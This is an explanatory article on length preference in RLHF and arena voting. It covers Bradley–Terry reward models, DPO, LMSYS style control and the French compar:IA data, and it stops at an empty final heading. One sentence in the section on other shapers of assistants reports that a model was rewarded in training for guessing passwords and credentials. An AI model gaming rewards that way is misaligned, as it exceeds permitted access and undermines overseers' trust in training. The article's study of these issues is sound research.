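# Why users tend to prefer longer, fuller answers, and whose preferences RLHF encodes

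## How people's choices between answers become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, rate higher. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The data for RLHF is mostly comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. People pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one, and models trained on their choices write longer answers.

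Suppose someone asks, "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?" and is shown two correct answers. One is 60 words long and lists the steps: blot the stain, cover it with dish soap and hydrogen peroxide, wait half an hour, wash, and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the mark has gone. The other is 300 words long. It gives the same steps, explains why they work, offers two other methods and adds a warning about wool and silk. If the person votes for the longer answer, the developer can't tell from that vote whether they preferred the explanation, the other methods, the warning or the length itself.

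A developer can learn less than one might think from a user's vote for the longer of two answers. The voter may have needed a method that only the longer answer included, for example because they had no peroxide in the house. They may have skimmed both answers and taken length as a sign of care, or they may simply like headings. The developer receives only the prompt, the two answers and the pick, so the record is the same in each case. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. In Lambert's own example of a ranking, an imagined annotator marks "Paris." as worse than a longer reply that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower.

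### From choices to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, people rank answers. Where several people judged the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that score well. The people in the first step are the labellers, meaning anyone whose comparisons or ratings are used in training, whether paid contractors or ordinary users.

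The classic case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked model-written answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

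The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. What connects such numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the gap in score from labellers' choices. If 60 of 100 labellers choose the 300-word answer about the shirt, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The gap in score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so here it is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. A 75% share would mean a gap of about 1.10, and a 90% share about 2.20.

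Training finds these gaps by making the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and large when it has the lower one. If one answer gets 60 votes and the other gets 40, the average loss is smallest when the first answer's score is about 0.405 higher.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of them, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A high score therefore means that an answer would probably beat the alternatives, though they could all be poor. The score also combines many influences into a single number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them, along with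 the labeller's psychology and the layout of the screen. The developer can't tell from a gap of 0.405 how much of it came from the extra 240 words.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the formula also assumes someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, but that people sometimes prefer C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. For example, a reader might choose the fuller answer in one pair and the clearer answer in the next. Developers still use the formula as a workable approximation.

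### From scores to behaviour

The language model in training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. It starts out as a copy of the reference model, which in the InstructGPT case was the version of GPT-3 that had learned to imitate the contractors. Training then looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

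The first term is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. An answer twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes ln 2, about 0.69.

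The number β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. When β is large, the policy stays close to that model and changes only where a small shift raises the score enough. A small β lets it move a long way for a slightly better score, so a slight preference among the labellers can become a strong habit in the model. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores become unreliable once the policy writes answers unlike any that the labellers saw. In this last stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Nobody read the new answers during training; the reward model scored them in place of the contractors, and the policy learned from its mistakes too.

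A shorter route leads to the same place. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

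r = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of their scores. The resulting expression for the chance that A beats B involves only the policy and the reference model, with no reward model. The developer can fit it directly to the labellers' choices. Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order.

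In theory, the two methods share a target, and a preference for length in the comparisons reaches the policy through either one. In practice, their results can differ. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO guarantees the limit on divergence only at the final solution, not during training, so it overfits its data more easily. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a commercial service that uses data in the same format. Customers supply prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and the tuned model becomes more likely to write the preferred kind.

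### Where the comparisons come from

Paid labelling is the older source of these choices. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They judged answers to other people's prompts and were told to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labellers could infer this wrongly. This matters for length in particular, because a contractor can see which answer covers more but has to guess how much the writer wants covered.

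An arena uses people's actual choices instead of a guess at them. Chatbot Arena, the best known, opened in 2023 as a public website where anyone can compare models for free. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers side by side from two models picked by the platform, and then votes for one of the answers, calls a tie or rejects both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported over 240,000 votes in the platform's first months, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million. The platform turns the votes into a public ranking, again using Bradley–Terry or a closely related method, but here each score belongs to a model rather than a single answer. It can also apply style control, a statistical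 adjustment that estimates how the models would rank if their answers did not differ in length and formatting.

Arena voters thus know what the person asking wanted, which paid labellers often do not. But arena voters judge by whatever standard they like, and nobody makes them read to the end. Arenas use votes to rank finished models, whereas developers pay for labels to train the next one, although the same kind of vote can serve both purposes. Companies also collect comparisons inside their own products, for instance when ChatGPT shows users two versions of an answer and asks them to choose one.

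A vote for the 300-word answer over the 60-word one shows which the voter preferred, but not whether either was good enough. Chatbot Arena also lets voters choose "both are bad", and Chen and colleagues tracked those verdicts between May 2023 and August 2024 for pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, evidently because voters had come to expect more. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People kept ranking the answers as before while growing less satisfied with both.

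Human comparisons are not the only thing that shapes an assistant. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test, a program can do the grading. Programs make mistakes too. Anthropic found in 2026 that some of its training environments had rewarded a model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Models also do much of the judging that people once did, often by applying written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document containing such principles, which Claude models use to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". People are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". In July Google (2026) listed human-preference data among the inputs to Gemini's later training, alongside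 example instructions and reinforcement-learning data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, material made by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models, but does not specify which of these serve as comparisons.

Outsiders cannot tell how much weight each input carries. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited, because the companies keep their training closed. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute every long answer from a 2026 model to a human vote. But a program cannot check whether an answer about a stained shirt is the right length, so a person, or a model that has learned from people's judgements, has to decide.

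### What it means to encode a preference

The common claim that RLHF makes a model encode human preferences can mean that the model predicts what people will choose, that it behaves as they would like, or that it serves their interests, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Reward models are built to predict people's choices between answers, and they do so tolerably well. The ones that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for better predictions.

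A reward model that predicts people's choices well does not guarantee that they will like the policy's answers, because it can be right about the pairs it has seen and wrong about the answers the policy later learns to write. In InstructGPT's case, labellers did like the results, preferring the largest model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. But these labellers were few, and the InstructGPT paper describes the model as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its labellers and researchers.

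People's votes alone can't establish whether a model serves their interests. A vote for an answer about removing a stain, for example, doesn't show whether the stain came out, or whether the reader found the warning about the dryer before switching it on. When OpenAI's team trained InstructGPT, they had labellers put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They also tested truthfulness on a separate set of questions, where InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Answers that please people often serve them too, but finding out when they do takes a separate measurement.

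### Length preference, length bias and completeness

If 60% of voters choose the longer of two answers, they show a length preference, whatever the cause. Length bias is the part of that preference that remains after accounting for the longer answer being better for the reader. The voter who had no peroxide and chose the 300-word answer for its other two methods adds to the preference but not to the bias, while the voter who assumed the longer answer was more careful adds to both. Their votes look the same in the data, so counting votes can establish a length preference, but establishing a bias also requires information about the answers or about what the readers were trying to do.

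If we use completeness as that extra knowledge, we still can't assume that the longer answer is more complete, though it often is. An answer is complete when it contains what the reader needs, and word count is a poor measure of that. The 60-word answer about the shirt includes the warning about the dryer, while a 300-word answer could explain the pigments in wine, compare four fabrics, get every fact right and leave the warning out.

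Developers have complained for years that their own models' answers are too long. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults in 2022. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that in some conversations about reducing harm the model's responses were "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable". Neither remark shows that labellers' choices caused the extra length. But an answer can be longer than developers want even when the extra words are accurate, and a labeller who sees only the two answers and has nothing at stake in either may well count the extra detail in the longer one's favour.

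## What arena votes show about length

Arenas hold the largest public record of people choosing between answers of different lengths. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, reexamined its record because many users thought the ranking looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though people who had used both tended to think Claude was much better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, an adjustment for length and formatting.

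### Adding length to the formula

LMSYS kept each model's Bradley–Terry score and added the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It measured length in tokens, which are word fragments, each about three-quarters of an English word.

P(A beats B) = σ(score_A − score_B + γ × length difference + three similar terms for formatting)

A regression then finds the scores and coefficients (the γ for length and its three counterparts) that best fit all the votes. Suppose two models usually split their votes evenly, but whichever writes more on a given prompt tends to win. The regression will give length a positive coefficient, which lowers the score of any model that habitually writes more than its rivals.

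LMSYS did not use the plain difference in tokens. It divided that difference by the total length of the two answers:

length difference = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the difference in length divided by the combined length is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as much, although the longer answer has 20 extra tokens in both cases. For the 300-word and 60-word answers about the wine stain, it would be 240/360, or about 0.67. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale to make their coefficients comparable.

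Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28, which turns an even contest into 56 to 44. In the earlier example, a vote of 60 to 40 meant a score gap of about 0.405. If the winner were one unit longer, style control would attribute 0.249 of that gap to length and leave 0.156, enough for about 54 votes in 100.

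When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. Leaving out formatting raised the coefficient for length only slightly, to 0.267. The adjustments changed the rankings of some well-known models.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
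| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but by its own figures the model stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but how far a model moves also depends on how it usually writes. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the adjustment for length and eight from the adjustment for formatting.

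LMSYS adapted the method from AlpacaEval, a test that uses no human votes. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a request about length could change the result. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. It won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise but still give all the necessary information.

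The correction used a regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction, and length, measured as tanh(length difference / its standard deviation). Because tanh flattens out, a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as 0.995. Setting the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, gave the corrected win rate. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places.

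AlpacaEval's judge is an AI, GPT-4, so its verdicts are not evidence of what people prefer, but they can be compared with people's votes. Across 38 models, correcting the verdicts for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which did not yet adjust for length, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests, though only weakly, that length influenced arena voters less than it influenced GPT-4, as the improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

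Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, appears to apply style control by default to ordinary chat. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made an exception for search, returning that ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable, so the influence of style had not faded with familiarity by then.

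### Votes in the middle of a conversation

People visit an arena to compare models, whereas Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by the votes of people who are using a chat application for other purposes. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs the application, and users can talk to whichever model they like. It occasionally offers them two answers side by side, one from that model and one from a rival, without naming the models. Users can decline the comparison before they see either answer.

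When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer answer won 67% of the time and the shorter one won 20%. These don't add up to 100% because users could also choose "both good" or "both bad". Among votes that picked a winner, the longer answer won about 77%.

That is a strong lean, but a gap of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, is also very large. These are also raw win rates, not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The longer answer may win because a better model wrote it, or because the shorter answer is a refusal. Google's models wrote the longest answers on the platform, and when Scale AI added length to its regression, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

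Scale AI also found that voters favoured answers that took longer to load. It suggested that people take a long wait as a sign of deeper thought, but allowed that an unmeasured factor might be responsible. Later evidence favours the second explanation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Busy periods at the companies hosting the models delayed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Those answers won no more often than others of the same length, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Scale AI's users probably liked something else about the slow answers, or about the models that wrote them.

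Scale AI verifies its users and knows more about them than most arenas do. Of these users, 32.3% are in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. English accounts for 64.8% of prompts. Scale AI reports that 88.6% of users have a college degree and more than half have an advanced or professional one. But the "college" group includes current students, and the "professional" group includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Still, only 5.1% have no education beyond high school.

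About 60% of participants voted on three comparisons or fewer, so a few enthusiasts can't have produced the result. Most asked everyday questions, and coding made up 12.4% of prompts. But Scale AI gives no separate figures for length by age, education or region. This young and highly educated group leaned towards long answers on average, and it is unclear whether older or less educated people would too.

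### What goes along with length

Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so a study that measures only length will attribute some of the appeal of this formatting to length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate these effects using 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA. The site's voters differ from Scale AI's, but nobody can say exactly how much, because compar:IA requires no account and collects no demographic data (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Schools and universities use the site widely, and science, technology and education make up about a third of the prompts.

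Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed the text each voter could see when voting, and they excluded ties. Their fullest regression covers 116 models and the 127,092 votes with complete measurements of length, five kinds of formatting, and language features such as readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety.

In that regression, a length advantage of one standard deviation (a typical gap between two answers to the same prompt) goes with 8.3% higher odds of winning. This modest difference would turn an even contest into 52 to 48. Bold text goes with 11.0% higher odds and a varied vocabulary with 16.8%. The researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50, so that length alone would not change an answer's score. When they kept only votes on randomly chosen pairs of models, the figures for bold text and vocabulary stayed close to their earlier values, while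 the figure for length dropped to 5.0%.

The 8.3% captures only part of the advantage that longer answers had with voters, because the regression also includes a cruder measure of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio falls as any text gets longer, since common words recur. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 26.3% lower odds of winning. A long answer therefore benefits twice in this regression, through its length, which the 8.3% measures, and through its lower ratio. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against giving a simple meaning to any of these overlapping estimates.

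Knowing the lengths of two answers hardly helps to predict the vote once the regression accounts for their formatting and which models wrote them. With formatting and the models' identities alone, it predicted the winner correctly in 63.5% of the votes. Adding length raised that to 63.7%, and adding all the language features raised it to 64.2%.

LMSYS found that length was a much stronger predictor of votes than bold text, while in the French data bold text is a slightly stronger predictor than length. This discrepancy may not reflect different tastes among French voters, because LMSYS measured relative differences in length while the French team measured absolute ones, the two groups controlled for different features, and the French votes include many models released after LMSYS published its analysis.

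### Diminishing returns

Extra length counts for much more when the answers are short. Zilinskas and colleagues split the French data at the median answer length, 691 tokens, and found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers, but only 6.3% among the longer ones. If the vote would otherwise be even, that means winning about 59% of votes among the shorter answers and 51.5% among the longer ones. Varied vocabulary showed the opposite pattern, with 4.5% higher odds among the shorter answers and 16.5% among the longer ones.

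This result supports a choice LMSYS had already made. LMSYS divided the length gap by the total length, which assumes that 20 extra tokens matter a good deal when added to a 20-token answer and hardly at all when added to a 500-token one. The French team used absolute differences, without that assumption, and found a similar pattern in the votes. The curve that Dubois and colleagues used for AlpacaEval has a different kind of diminishing returns. It flattens as the gap between two answers grows, but it gives the same value for 520 tokens against 500 as for 40 against 20.

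The French pattern of diminishing returns is consistent with both a length preference and a length bias. We would expect it if voters were choosing sensibly, because a reader who wants a question covered gains a lot from the second hundred words and little from the tenth hundred. We would also expect it if they were judging by appearance, because an extra paragraph is easier to notice in a short answer than in a long one.

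### Does the adjustment find the better model?

Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and GPT-5.3 rises 43. The arena's public ranking, which applies its own style control by default, is similarly sensitive to adjustment. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on the raw votes and first with style control, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

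Most people who follow AI would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues found that it generally agreed less with tests that don't depend on votes. If length and formatting merely distorted people's judgement, adjusting for them should have increased the agreement. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation fell to 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment also lowered the agreement slightly on all seven benchmarks they used, and the full adjustment lowered it on six.

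Those drops are within the margin of error, and the index comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models with the most striking moves. So the check doesn't show that the adjustment does harm, but it does remove the main reason to believe that an adjusted ranking is a purer measure of ability. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported doesn't contradict this, because they used people's votes as the standard.

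A likely reason is that style control also removes the benefits that come with length. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression estimates an average score for each model but doesn't measure the quality of individual answers. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression will attribute the improvement to length.

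The two teams that developed the method classify length differently. LMSYS calls it a confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison between two models. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a route by which the model's own choices affect the judge. The arithmetic is much the same, but "mediator" fits better, since a model writes more partly because it has more to say. A regression on past votes can't show how the 300-word answer about the shirt would have done at 60 words, because the result depends on which parts someone chooses to cut.

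In the French data, part of the pattern comes from differences between models. Bold text goes with 11.0% higher odds of winning when each model has a separate score, and 29.1% higher odds when it doesn't. Models that voters rank highly also tend to format more, with a correlation of 0.60. Perhaps good models have learned to lay out their answers well, or perhaps voters rate models highly because of the layout. Either way, a developer who tunes a model to win arena votes has a reason to make its answers longer and use more bold text.

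*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, but that preference was associated with lower scores on the safety parts of a separate rubric. This comes closer to showing a length bias than any arena ranking does, because the rubric measures quality independently of the votes and the extra words evidently did not make the answers safer. It is still a correlation, and the longer answers might have helped readers in ways that a safety rubric doesn't cover.

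### The experiment that is missing

Only an experiment that changes an answer's length but not its content can isolate the effect of length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for a randomised test of presentation in September 2026, and no arena appears to have published a trial of length. Dubois and colleagues came closest by asking one model for longer and shorter answers, but an AI judged the answers, and their content changed along with their length.

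The difficulty is that nearly anything that lengthens an answer also changes what it says. For the question about the shirt, a trial would need at least these versions:

- the original 60 words;
- the same steps spread over 300 words, with restatements and pleasantries but no new information;
- 300 words with the two extra methods and the warning about wool and silk;
- 300 words with the original steps and a passage on the chemistry of wine pigments.

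Each voter would see two versions chosen at random. If the padded version beat the original, voters would be rewarding length itself. If only the version with extra methods won, they would be rewarding useful content. The version with pigments would show whether any new information is enough. The designers would also have to vary bold text and headings separately from length, and start from answers of several lengths, because extra words seem to count much more when an answer is short.

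*Worth the Wait?* also reports a randomised experiment on how answers are delivered, though not on their length. From March 2026, when a visitor to compar:IA opened with a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared bit by bit as usual, or displayed the stored one all at once. Across the 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared bit by bit and 29% when it appeared all at once.

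Voters also described the instant version as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, though the text was identical. Their calling a longer answer "more complete" is therefore weak evidence that it is. The finding also poses a practical problem for a trial of length, because a longer answer takes longer to appear at the same speed, so the designers could equalise the speed or the total time but not both.

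### Where the preference weakens

People care less about length when they want a fact. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 on answers from models that can search the web. Using LMSYS's method, they found a length coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for factual look-ups. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in length would give the longer one about 58% of the votes overall and 54% on look-ups. They stress that these are correlations.

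This seems to conflict with the French finding that length counted most among short answers, because answers to look-ups were the shortest on the site, averaging 168 words against 393 for requests for analysis. The two results are compatible if voters care about whether an answer has covered the question. At 168 words, a factual answer may already contain everything the person wanted, while an analysis has probably left something out. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

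Voters still leaned towards longer answers in longer conversations, when they had more evidence to judge by, including how each model handled a follow-up. In the French data, about 11% of votes came after more than one exchange. Among these votes, the association with bold text nearly disappeared, falling from 15.8% to 3.1%, but the association with length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

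Users may prefer shorter answers for simple tasks. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Juneja and colleagues as evidence that they often do. Neither Miroyan and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues report a kind of task on which the longer answer tends to lose, but the French team broke down only formatting by task, not length, so there could be such tasks that its averages don't show.

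Some people may also nearly always prefer the shorter answer, which the averages wouldn't show. The French data don't record which votes came from the same person, so they can't show whether a few voters choose the shorter answer every time or most voters choose it occasionally. Telling these apart requires data that link each judgement to the person who made it, as the PRISM dataset does.

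## Why a reader chooses the longer answer

A voter who picks the 300-word answer about the wine stain may have found something useful in the extra text. They may have asked a vague question and picked the answer that covered more of what they could have meant. The length may have persuaded them that the model knew its subject. Or they may have favoured the fuller answer because of how the vote was set up, since they saw both answers side by side and didn't have to try the advice in either. Several of these explanations can be true of the same vote, but they lead to different predictions, especially about what happens when somebody lengthens an answer without improving it.

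### More information

If people choose longer answers because they can use the extra content, they should favor answers that add useful information over those that add only padding. Each addition should also affect their choice less as the answer gets closer to covering what they need.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, turned the idea into a formula for the quality that a judge sees in an answer:

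quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and is by definition independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text could not be predicted from the question. Conditional entropy rose with the word count.

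They then varied one part at a time on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 both writing the answers and judging them against its own ordinary ones. To lower desirability, they asked for answers of about the same length that were biased, illogical, self-contradictory, offensive or full of broad, unrelated detail. These won far fewer than half of their comparisons. Three copies of an ordinary answer pasted together also won less than half. When they varied the information instead, detailed answers did better than concise ones, as Dubois and colleagues had found.

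They also asked GPT-4 for answers of particular lengths and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

Each increase in length helped an answer less than the one before, and the last increase hurt it. The information account predicts this pattern, but the judge was an AI. The published version, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025), presents the split as an explanation of how language models judge answers.

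In the one human check, twenty-five professionals and researchers from the technology industry, all with expertise in language models, compared some of the same answers. They chose the concise answers over the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed answers over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, close to GPT-4's 16.0% and 65.8%. Hu and colleagues report no human judgments of the repeated or rambling answers, so the evidence that padded answers lose these comparisons comes only from GPT-4.

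The same 25 people also compared each answer with one from its own length band. In these comparisons, concise answers won 29.6% of the time and detailed ones 58.9%. Matching the lengths removed about half of the concise answers' shortfall and about a quarter of the detailed answers' lead. The remaining differences may still partly reflect length, because the bands are 200 words wide and a 60-word answer counts as matched with one of 190 words.

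The formula is also weak as an explanation. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is, so a paragraph on the chemistry of wine pigments might score as well as one on a second way to remove them. When irrelevant detail loses, the formula explains the loss as low desirability, so it can fit almost any result. The experiments are more informative. At least one judge scored answers higher for added content and lower for repetition. The diminishing returns in the French arena votes are consistent with this, although Zilinskas and colleagues say their data can't distinguish completeness from bias.

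### Cover for an unclear question

A longer answer can also cover more of the things a question might mean. Suppose three people each type "How do I get red wine out?" One has just spilled it on a shirt, one has found an old stain on a tablecloth, and one is looking at a carpet. The model can't tell which person is asking, and all three cases are equally likely. A short answer covers only the shirt, while a long one covers all three cases but makes each person read more to find the part they need.

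Let an answer be worth 1 to a person if it covers their case and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the extra cost of reading the long one, in the same units. The average values are:

short answer: 1/3

long answer: 1 − c

The long answer is better on average when c is below 2/3. That threshold is high because it rests on the assumption that the possible meanings of the question are all equally likely. If 80% of the people who ask it mean the shirt, the short answer is worth 0.8, and the long one is better only when c is below 0.2.

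Votes follow a different rule, because each voter knows what they meant. The person with the shirt prefers the short answer whatever the reading effort, c. The other two got nothing from the short answer, so the long answer wins two votes to one whenever c is between 0 and 1. When c is 0.8, the long answer is worth 0.2 on average and the short answer is worth 0.33, but the long answer still wins because votes don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer.

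A paid labeller judging this question for somebody else doesn't know which case applies. If c is below 2/3, every labeller who reasons carefully will pick the long answer, even though one asker in three would have been happier with the short one.

In ordinary use, the person with the carpet can also resolve the ambiguity more easily, by replying "I meant a carpet" and getting a second short answer. If that exchange takes effort f, starting with a short answer is worth 1 − 2f/3 on average, and the long answer is better only when c, the effort of reading it, is below 2f/3. With f at 0.3, the long answer stops being worthwhile when c reaches 0.2, compared with 0.67 when nobody can follow up. Most arena votes come too early to reflect this, since about nine in ten of the French votes followed a single exchange.

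If people prefer longer answers because those answers cover more possible meanings of a question, the preference should be strongest when the question is vague. Miroyan and colleagues found a weaker preference for length in factual look-ups, which fits this explanation because a request for a date leaves little to interpret. But they sorted prompts by purpose, and look-ups differ from requests for analysis in many ways besides clarity. The preference should also weaken once a follow-up has clarified what the person meant. In the French data, it fell only slightly in longer conversations, and the drop could have been due to chance.

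The model could also ask for missing details before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people with real questions about their own health, who often don't know which details matter. In an early round of interviews, one version of the chatbot had to ask four to ten questions before answering, and participants valued the questions despite the wait. The team then trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to seek context and compared it with the unmodified model in a blinded study. The 130 participants used both, in random order, and rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. Unlike the unmodified model, that version also kept its best answer so far in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the preference.

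These participants judged a whole conversation, whereas an arena voter who judges the first reply would be comparing a question with an answer and would have little reason to vote for the question.

Covering every possibility can also make a model perform worse later in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece, and found that models did worse on five of six tasks when their replies were longer. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more guesses about what the user wants, and that these guesses cause confusion in later turns. But they grouped conversations by the length the models happened to produce, so the models may have written more because they were already struggling.

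### Length as a sign of knowledge

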